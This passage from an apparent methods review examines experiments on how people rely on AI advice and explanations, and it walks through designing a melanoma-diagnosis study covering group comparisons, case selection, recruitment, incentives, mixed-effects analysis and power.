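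Both versions of the study also appear to contain an error. They give negative correlations between trust and following the AI's advice within each of the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35), but the overall correlation is given as 0.425, and the groups' averages were too similar for both to be right. The three figures are probably correlations between trust and using the evidence, because their average, −0.29, matches the overall correlation between those two measures.

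How easily people can reach the evidence seems to matter. Warren and colleagues report that in earlier studies only 10% to 28% of people clicked links to sources. In their own experiment, where the documents opened on the same screen, 64% of people opened both documents for every claim. If few people click links, sources in other experiments may have helped partly because they looked credible. The quantity of evidence may matter too. When Si and colleagues put ten passages beside a wrong explanation, people were right 43% of the time, not significantly better than with the explanation alone.

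### What newer models have changed

Experiments with later models only partly support Si's warning. In a larger study with a proper answer-only comparison, Kim and colleagues again found that explanations increase reliance on wrong answers. Warren and colleagues found no significant increase when people had evidence at hand. With ChatGPT-5 on the LSAT, explanations were associated with more correction of errors. These studies changed the task and the design as well as the model, so they can't show whether better models write less misleading explanations.

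None of these studies repeats Si's most worrying comparison, between people who read a wrong explanation and people who judged the same claims without help. A direct retest would give the claims from Si's study to a current model and add a group that sees only the model's verdict. The model would presumably make fewer errors, but the remaining ones might be harder to catch.

### Deciding whether to let the AI answer

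In all of these experiments, people saw the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) also studied delegation in *AI, Take the Wheel*, where people let an AI act before they know its answer. They ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams and chose AI teammates from 16 systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In one kind of round, an AI teammate could answer on its own once it was confident, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. Teams could mute it beforehand. One team muted its AI immediately after it answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ. Because teams had to decide whether to mute an AI before seeing its next answer, an explanation of that answer couldn't help them, and they had to judge the AI by its record. The researchers estimated that muting raised the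 scores of eight of the nine teams, but that 73% of the decisions to mute came later than ideal.

In the other kind of round, the team first agreed on an answer, then saw two AIs' answers, confidence scores and explanations before giving a final answer.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
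| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

This is a large gain over both the people and the AIs, but the question writers had aimed for it by writing questions on which people and AIs would have different weaknesses. Teams missed a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where one could have helped them, and gave up a correct answer of their own for a wrong one in 1.7%. But when one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other was right, teams failed to switch 64.5% of the time.

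Explanations seem to have played a small part in teams' decisions to revise their answers. An observer who watched recordings of the games attributed 54.8% of revised answers to agreement between the AIs, 35.0% to the team's own knowledge and only 4.4% to explanations. Teams tended to choose answers whose explanations contained quotations or repeated words from the question, but coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question, as rated by a language model, were better signs that an answer was correct. Citing specific clues from the question was among the best predictors of both a team's choice and a correct answer. No team played without explanations, so it is unclear from these results whether explanations improved the final answers.

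Teams became better at choosing between AIs that disagreed, picking the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% later. Seeing each AI succeed and fail probably helped, and most chatbot users get far less feedback than quiz players do.

### Questions with no agreed answer

People also ask language models whether to take a promotion or spend more time with their children. No answer to such a question counts as correct, so joint accuracy, overreliance and underreliance are all undefined. Researchers can still count how often people change their minds after advice, but they can't classify those changes as good or bad.

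In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) instead asked which AI advisor people would choose. Their 121 participants completed a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as choosing between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. GPT-5.5 had written arguments for each option from each of the two competing values, so it could recommend staying home out of care for the friend, or going to the party for the sake of one's reputation. The researchers used each participant's questionnaire to work out which option their values favoured, and showed three advisors side by side.

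| Advisor's recommendation | Advisor's reasons | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Option favoured by the person's values | From the person's stronger value | 31% |
| Option favoured by the person's values | From the competing value | 29% |
| The other option | From the person's stronger value | 40% |

Park and colleagues conclude that people seeking advice prefer an advisor who shares their reasons but recommends a different decision, though the design gives grounds for doubt. Two of the three advisors recommended the option that the person's values favoured and differed only in their reasons. People who cared only about the recommendation would have split their choices between these two if they wanted that option, but would all have chosen the third if they wanted the other. The two together received 60% of choices, in about equal shares. The researchers also inferred the favoured option from a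 questionnaire instead of asking participants what they would do, so some people who chose the "opposing" advisor may have agreed with it. Adding a fourth advisor, who recommends the other option because of the competing value, would separate these possibilities.

The preference did not carry over when participants picked an advisor for new tasks without seeing what it would say. The results were clearer on whether they wanted an advisor at all. They declined all three advisors in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% about who could draft a message for them to review, and 38% about who could act on their behalf. Consulting and acting involved the same six tasks, so the rise from 12% to 38% reflects how much control people were willing to give up.

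These choices measure how willing people are to use an advisor, which may have little to do with whether its advice is good for them. A study of the decisions themselves would need a standard set in advance, such as whether people can state the best case against their choice or still endorse it months later. Fluent reasons could make people more satisfied with a choice without improving it by either standard.

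## How should a study of joint accuracy and reliance be designed?

Suppose a health service is considering a concept bottleneck model (CBM) to help general practitioners tell melanoma from harmless moles in magnified photographs. The model looks for six features, such as black dots at the edge of the mole. Before buying it, the service wants to know whether doctors diagnose better when they can see or edit the features than when they see only the model's diagnosis. The experiments by Bogani and colleagues are a good template, but the service would have to change several of their design choices.

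### Five groups

The study needs five groups of doctors: no AI, advice only, advice with the model's confidence score, advice with the six concepts, and advice with concepts that the doctor can edit.

| Comparison | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| Advice only against no AI | The effect of the advice |
| Advice with confidence against advice only | The effect of one extra number |
| Concepts shown against advice only | The effect of seeing the concepts |
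| Concepts shown against advice with confidence | Whether concepts help more than a number that costs almost nothing |
| Concepts editable against concepts shown | The effect of being able to edit |

These comparisons work only if the groups differ in nothing else. The groups with concepts therefore shouldn't see the confidence score. Each concept should appear as either present or absent, because a box that fades as the model's confidence drops would reveal that confidence. All five groups should also read the same illustrated guide to the features. In the sparrow and email experiments, only the groups with concepts received the guide.

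Comparing the doctors with the AI alone is straightforward here, but harder when the decision is more than a yes or no. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) scored the quality of clinicians' treatment decisions, and estimated the result of always following the AI by sampling unaided clinicians' decisions that happened to match its advice.

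Each doctor should work in only one of the five conditions. Having every doctor work in all five would take fewer people, but a doctor who has just seen the concepts on 20 cases will keep looking for black dots after the display is removed.

### Should doctors answer before they see the advice?

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical sequential trial. Participants read a profile of a person, make a yes-or-no prediction and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. They then see the AI's prediction with a written explanation, and must pick out the features the explanation highlighted to show that they read it. They then answer and rate their confidence again. The first answers are needed to calculate RAIR and RSR. RAIR is the rate at which people end up right when only the AI was right at first, and RSR is the rate at which they end up right when only they were right at first. Of the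 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential protocol and four used a concurrent one, including some that used both.

The drawback is that answering first changes how people behave. A doctor who has already entered "harmless" has studied the photograph and has an answer to defend. In the puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, students who were surer of their first answer were less likely to adopt the AI's (odds ratio 0.58). That was an unplanned analysis of 27 people, though, and confident people might resist advice under any protocol. For a study of explanations, the reading check is probably a bigger distortion, because the health service also wants to know whether doctors bother to read the explanation.

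*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments on the timing of advice. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from a face-recognition model that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. In one experiment, 80 people saw the advice next to half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the other half. They asked for it 27% of the time. On pairs that the model got right, they were slightly less accurate when they had to ask (odds ratio 0.87, p = 0.049). On pairs it got wrong, they seemed more accurate when they had to ask, but the difference was not significant. Overall accuracy did not differ. Kokje and colleagues conclude from the three experiments that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but also increase underreliance.

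Their last experiment complicates that conclusion. In one condition, 86 people answered alone and saw the AI's advice only if it contradicted them. The published breakdown of their answers implies these rates:

| | Advice shown with the faces | Advice shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all pairs | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| Person wrong when the AI was right | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Person wrong when the AI was wrong | 28% | 38% |

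Here delayed advice had the opposite effects. People rejected fewer right predictions, probably because they could see from a disagreement exactly which pairs to check again. But they made more mistakes on the pairs that the AI got wrong. On 26% of those pairs their first answer was also wrong, so no advice appeared to prompt a second look. When wrong advice did appear, they kept their right answer 84% of the time. Kokje and colleagues don't count the shared errors as overreliance, since nobody saw the advice, but in a clinic each would be a wrong diagnosis. The melanoma study should therefore show the advice on every case, even when the doctor already agrees with it.

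None of these experiments isolates the effect of answering first, because the delayed versions also hid some of the advice. Until one does, the safest choice is to copy the way doctors will use the product. The study should be sequential if doctors will have to record their own diagnosis before opening the AI's, and concurrent if the advice will appear with the photograph.

A concurrent study can still estimate how often people adopt the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this by comparing people who see the advice with a group working without AI on each case. Suppose the AI wrongly calls a mole melanoma, and 40% of doctors without AI make the same mistake. The advice could then change the answers of the other 60%. If 55% of doctors who see the advice call the mole melanoma, the share has risen by 15 points out of a possible 60, an acceptance rate of 25%. Averaging these rates separately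 for right and wrong advice gives a rough equivalent of the sequential measures, but for the whole group rather than for individual doctors.

*Beyond AI advice* sets the acceptance rate to zero for cases where people move away from the AI's answer. It would be better to keep the negative values. In small groups, chance alone will push some cases in each direction, so zeroing only the movements away from the AI makes people look more compliant than they are.

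### Which photographs to include

If the model is right on 90% of photographs in ordinary use, a realistic set of 40 contains four errors, too few to show much about how doctors handle wrong advice. Kokje and colleagues kept their model's true accuracy, so participants saw only three errors in each block of 40 pairs, and the researchers acknowledge that their tests on the pairs the model got wrong may have lacked power. The melanoma study should include more errors than the model usually makes, say 10 among 40 photographs.

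The errors that participants see should be the model's own. Seven of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis simulated the AI, which lets researchers decide, perhaps without meaning to, how easy its mistakes are to spot. The errors should also come from a large pool. Bogani and colleagues drew each person's two wrong predictions from a pool of only four bird photographs in one experiment and six emails in the other. A finding about how people respond to wrong advice could therefore depend on the oddities of those four photographs. If each doctor sees 10 errors drawn from a pool of 40, no single photograph matters much.

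People notice extra errors, which may change how much they rely on the AI. Kokje and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants adjusted their reliance to the AI's accuracy without being told what it was. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) preregistered the hypotheses that people who see more errors use the AI less and that errors on easy cases reduce use more than errors on hard ones. Doctors who see an error in one of every four photographs may become more sceptical of the AI than they would be in a clinic. The instructions should give the AI's accuracy on the photographs in the study and explain that the set is harder than usual.

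The researchers then have to convert the results to the mix of cases that doctors see in practice. Correcting for the AI's error rate isn't enough, because melanomas are also far more common in the study than in a clinic. The table shows invented results for two of the groups, assuming that 5% of the clinic's photographs show melanoma and that the model is right on 90% of melanomas and 90% of moles.

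| | Photographs in the study | Per 1,000 in the clinic | Doctors right, advice only | Doctors right, concepts shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, AI right | 15 | 45 | 90% | 90% |
| Melanoma, AI wrong | 5 | 5 | 40% | 60% |
| Mole, AI right | 15 | 855 | 90% | 85% |
| Mole, AI wrong | 5 | 95 | 45% | 55% |
| **Accuracy in the study** | | | **78%** | **80%** |
| **Accuracy in the clinic** | | | **85%** | **82%** |

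Concepts raise accuracy by two points in the study but would lower it by three in the clinic, where most photographs show moles that the AI gets right. Per 1,000 clinic photographs, doctors with concepts would catch one more melanoma and raise about 33 more false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed cancer does compared with an unnecessary biopsy. The clinic figures are estimates that assume doctors would behave the same way in both settings.

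### Which people to recruit

Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, and almost half used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. This is a serious limitation if experienced people use advice differently.

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people from Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. Both groups first took a short course on praising students, which recommends praising effort and not just saying "good job". They then judged whether tutors' comments to students were effective praise. GPT-4 gave them advice, which was right on 16 of the 20 comments in each condition.

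Chen and colleagues report that novices overrelied more than tutors (74% against 66%) and underrelied less (13% against 20%). However, these averages include the condition without AI, in which nobody had any advice to rely on. Separating the conditions gives a clearer picture:

| | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, advice only | Novices, no AI | Novices, advice only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on comments the AI misjudged | 52% | 66% | 54% | 76% |
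| Wrong on comments the AI judged correctly | 25% | 21% | 22% | 13% |
| Correct overall | 70% | 70% | 71% | 74% |

Both groups got about half of the difficult comments wrong without AI, so most of the apparent overreliance was ordinary error. Wrong advice raised the tutors' error rate by 14 percentage points and the novices' by 22, while correct advice lowered them by about 4 and 9. The novices responded more strongly to the advice, and they benefited more because the AI was usually right.

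The tutors were no more skilled than the novices at this task when they worked alone, so this doesn't show that skill makes people resist advice. The tutors were also much younger, with an average age of 22 against 39. They may have resisted the advice because they thought of themselves as experts. Because a job title is a poor measure of expertise, every doctor in the melanoma study should diagnose ten photographs unaided before the researchers assign the groups. The researchers can then check whether concepts help weaker and stronger diagnosticians differently.

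Crowd workers are cheaper to recruit than doctors, and they are suitable when ordinary people will use the system, as in detecting phishing emails. In a melanoma study, they can help find faults in the screen design, but most of them could not judge whether the concepts are right.

When professionals are scarce, each can decide some cases with AI advice and some without, so the study doesn't need a separate group without AI. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, each clinician decided four cases and received no advice on one of them, chosen at random. But having just seen advice on similar cases may change how clinicians decide the unaided one, so a separate group is safer if the researchers can recruit one.

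### Pay, practice and feedback

A crowd worker who misses a melanoma in a study harms nobody, so payment has to provide the reason to decide carefully. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 crowd studies of human-AI decisions. Of the 88 that described their payments, 41 paid a flat fee with no bonus, so careful work earned no more than guessing. Researchers rarely explained how they had chosen the amounts.

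A bonus can also distort reliance. In the experiments by Bogani and colleagues, everyone earned £1.30, and the top five in each group won £5 prizes, which added an average of about 29 pence per participant. Someone who always followed the AI would score 8 out of 10, probably not enough to win, so the best way to compete for a prize was to disagree with the AI occasionally. Kokje and colleagues offered a bonus to the top 10%, which creates the same incentive.

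Paying participants for each correct answer avoids this problem. If a missed melanoma does more harm than a false alarm, it should also reduce their pay more. Doctors may need only a fair fee for their time, but the instructions should still tell them how serious each kind of error is. Otherwise some will aim for the most correct answers and others will try not to miss any melanomas, and these differences will obscure the effect of the concepts.

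Researchers should not pay people specifically for working without the AI, unless they want to study the effect of doing so. In a study of explanations, such payments would make it hard to tell whether the explanations or the payments had changed people's behaviour. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes an experiment on these payments, in which one group earns a bonus for any correct answer reached independently and another earns it only on cases where the AI's confidence is low.

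Before assignment, all the doctors should practise with the editable version on a few separate photographs and learn the right answers. This practice also shows the researchers who uses the editing feature. Nobody should receive feedback during the main task. Bogani and colleagues withheld it because people often can't check a decision straight away in real settings, and because feedback would let participants learn from one case to the next.

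The order of the photographs should be random. Chen and colleagues made the AI's first five answers right in every condition, to stop participants losing confidence in it. All four errors therefore fell among the remaining 15 comments, and the initial run of correct answers may have made participants more willing to accept those errors.

### Analysing the answers

The answers in such a study aren't independent. Some doctors are better than others, and some photographs are harder for everyone. A *mixed-effects model* allows for both by estimating how much people and photographs vary. For each answer, the model is

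log(P ÷ (1 − P)) = group + AI right or wrong + group × AI right or wrong + doctor + photograph

where P is the probability of a correct answer. The product term allows concepts to have one effect when the AI is right and another when it is wrong. The doctor and photograph terms are *random effects*, which means that the model treats these doctors and photographs as samples from larger populations.

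Researchers often account for differences between people but not between cases. In the first face-matching experiment, differences between face pairs accounted for about 32% of the variation on the model's scale, and differences between people for 11%. Chen and colleagues ran analyses of variance on each person's average scores, which ignores differences between the comments. One of their tests also treated the five averages from each participant as if they came from five different people.

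Bogani and colleagues included random effects for both people and photographs. Their models allowed some photographs to be harder than others, but did not allow the benefit of concepts to vary between photographs. Adding a random effect for that variation would give a better estimate of how the results apply to new photographs. Such models sometimes fail to produce a stable answer, and researchers then have to simplify them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a preregistration that specifies when to use a simpler model, which stops researchers from choosing whichever version gives the best result.

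The preregistration should also list the comparisons that matter. Five groups can form ten pairs, and the usual Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. A raw p-value of 0.012 becomes 0.12 if the researchers test all ten pairs, but 0.036 if they commit to three in advance. For the health service, the three might be advice only versus no AI, concepts shown versus advice only, and concepts editable versus concepts shown.

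The main analysis has to count every doctor in their assigned group, including those who never edit a concept. Attention checks should come before assignment, so that one group's screen can't cause more people to fail them, as may have happened in the sparrow experiment.

The same caution applies to anything that people choose to open. In another of the face-matching experiments, participants always saw the AI's advice and could ask for a score showing how similar the two faces were. When the advice was right, they were less accurate on the pairs where they asked for the score. Kokje and colleagues call the scores "actually detrimental", but people probably asked for them on the pairs they found hardest. A fair comparison includes all the pairs where the score was available on request and all those where it appeared automatically, and this showed no significant difference.

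### How many people are enough?

In the sparrow experiment, about 86 people in each group saw two wrong predictions each, which makes 172 answers per group. If about 60% of those answers are correct, the standard error of the difference between two groups is

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 172) ≈ 0.053

The 95% margin is 1.96 times this, or about 10 percentage points. If people with concepts did 8 points better on the AI's errors, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 18. The true difference would have to be about 15 points for the study to have an 80% chance of a significant result, even without correcting for multiple comparisons.

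The real margin is wider, because two answers from one person tell researchers less than two answers from different people. If each person judges m such cases and the correlation between their answers is ρ, the number of people needed grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The power analysis for the sepsis study allowed for correlations between 0.1 and 0.4. With those values, reducing the margin to 5 points would take roughly these numbers of people per group:

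| Wrong predictions per person | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 410 | 520 |
| 5 | 210 | 380 |
| 10 | 140 | 340 |

Showing each person more errors greatly reduces the number of people a study needs to recruit if the correlation is low, but helps much less if it is high. A pilot study to estimate the correlation is therefore worth the expense.

Adding participants can't make up for having too few photographs. Suppose the effect of concepts varies across misdiagnosed photographs with a standard deviation of 10 points, because some wrong diagnoses come with an obvious concept error and others don't. Even with unlimited participants, the margin of error for the average effect would be at least about 10 points with four such photographs and about 3 points with 40.

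Simulation accounts for all of this together. Researchers assume a plausible effect, simulate answers that vary realistically between people and photographs, run the planned analysis, and repeat this a thousand times. The study's power is the share of runs in which the analysis detects the effect. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) used this method for experiments in which people rate machine-written text, and found that typical designs were too small to detect a difference of 5 points on a 100-point scale unless at least ten people rated each of 100 items.

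A power simulation is useful only if it covers the comparison that matters. Bogani and colleagues used a simulation to choose a sample of at least 85 participants per group, which gave them 82% power to detect a small interaction between the type of support, the correct answer and the AI's accuracy. That 82% doesn't apply to detecting a difference between concepts and plain advice.

By these estimates, the study would need five groups of 140, or 700 doctors in total, and more if their answers are strongly correlated. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged 309 participants. A health service that can recruit only 300 doctors would do better to run two groups of 150 (advice only and concepts shown) than five groups of 60. It could use the doctors' unaided diagnoses from before the assignment as a rough baseline, and test editing later if the concepts proved useful.

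The researchers should also state beforehand the smallest improvement that would justify buying the system, for example three points. If the whole confidence interval lies below three points, the study has shown that the concepts help too little to justify the purchase. If the interval runs from −5 to +9, the result is inconclusive, and the report should not describe it as "no effect".

### What to report

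Readers can judge the study and combine it with others if the report gives:

- who took part, how accurate they were unaided, and what they earned
- screenshots and full instructions for every group
- whether the AI was real, and its accuracy both in testing and on the study's cases
- how many different cases there were, how many the AI got wrong, and how the researchers chose them
- accuracy in each group, with confidence intervals, for right and wrong advice separately
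- the denominator of every reliance measure
- confidence in right and wrong answers separately, and time per case
- how many people the researchers excluded from each group, and why
- the planned comparisons, and any departure from the plan
- the individual answers, as anonymous data

Decision time is easy to overlook. In the tutoring study, highlighting and written reasons raised the time per comment from about 6 seconds to between 10 and 13, without a significant gain in accuracy. Kaur and colleagues provide a template for reporting payments and a public collection of payment schemes from earlier studies.

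### Field trials and long-term studies

Even a well-designed experiment lasts about an hour, and the doctors know that researchers are watching. Chen and colleagues suggest that their participants may have read the explanations carefully because they were in an experiment, and that a teacher working late at night might just follow the AI. In a field trial, doctors use the system on their own patients with their usual workload. The AI makes errors at its natural rate, so a doctor may see dozens of correct diagnoses before a wrong one.

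A field trial also needs a different design. If the software showed concepts for only some of a doctor's patients, she would carry what she learned from one patient to the next. It is better to randomize whole clinics, but this requires many clinics because doctors in the same clinic tend to work alike. The correct diagnosis is also harder to establish, since a biopsy settles it only for patients who have one. Researchers therefore have to follow the patients whom doctors sent home to find any melanomas the doctors missed.

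Raees and Papangelis point out that most experiments measure reliance in a single session, and that researchers rarely test whether people lose skills by relying on an AI. Over several months, doctors may learn which kinds of mole the model gets wrong, or they may stop looking at the concepts. Researchers could record how often doctors open or edit the concepts each month, and test them without AI on new photographs before the trial and a year later. If doctors with concepts did better on the later test than doctors with plain advice, they would have learned something from the concepts, even if the concepts had made no difference to joint accuracy in the first week.
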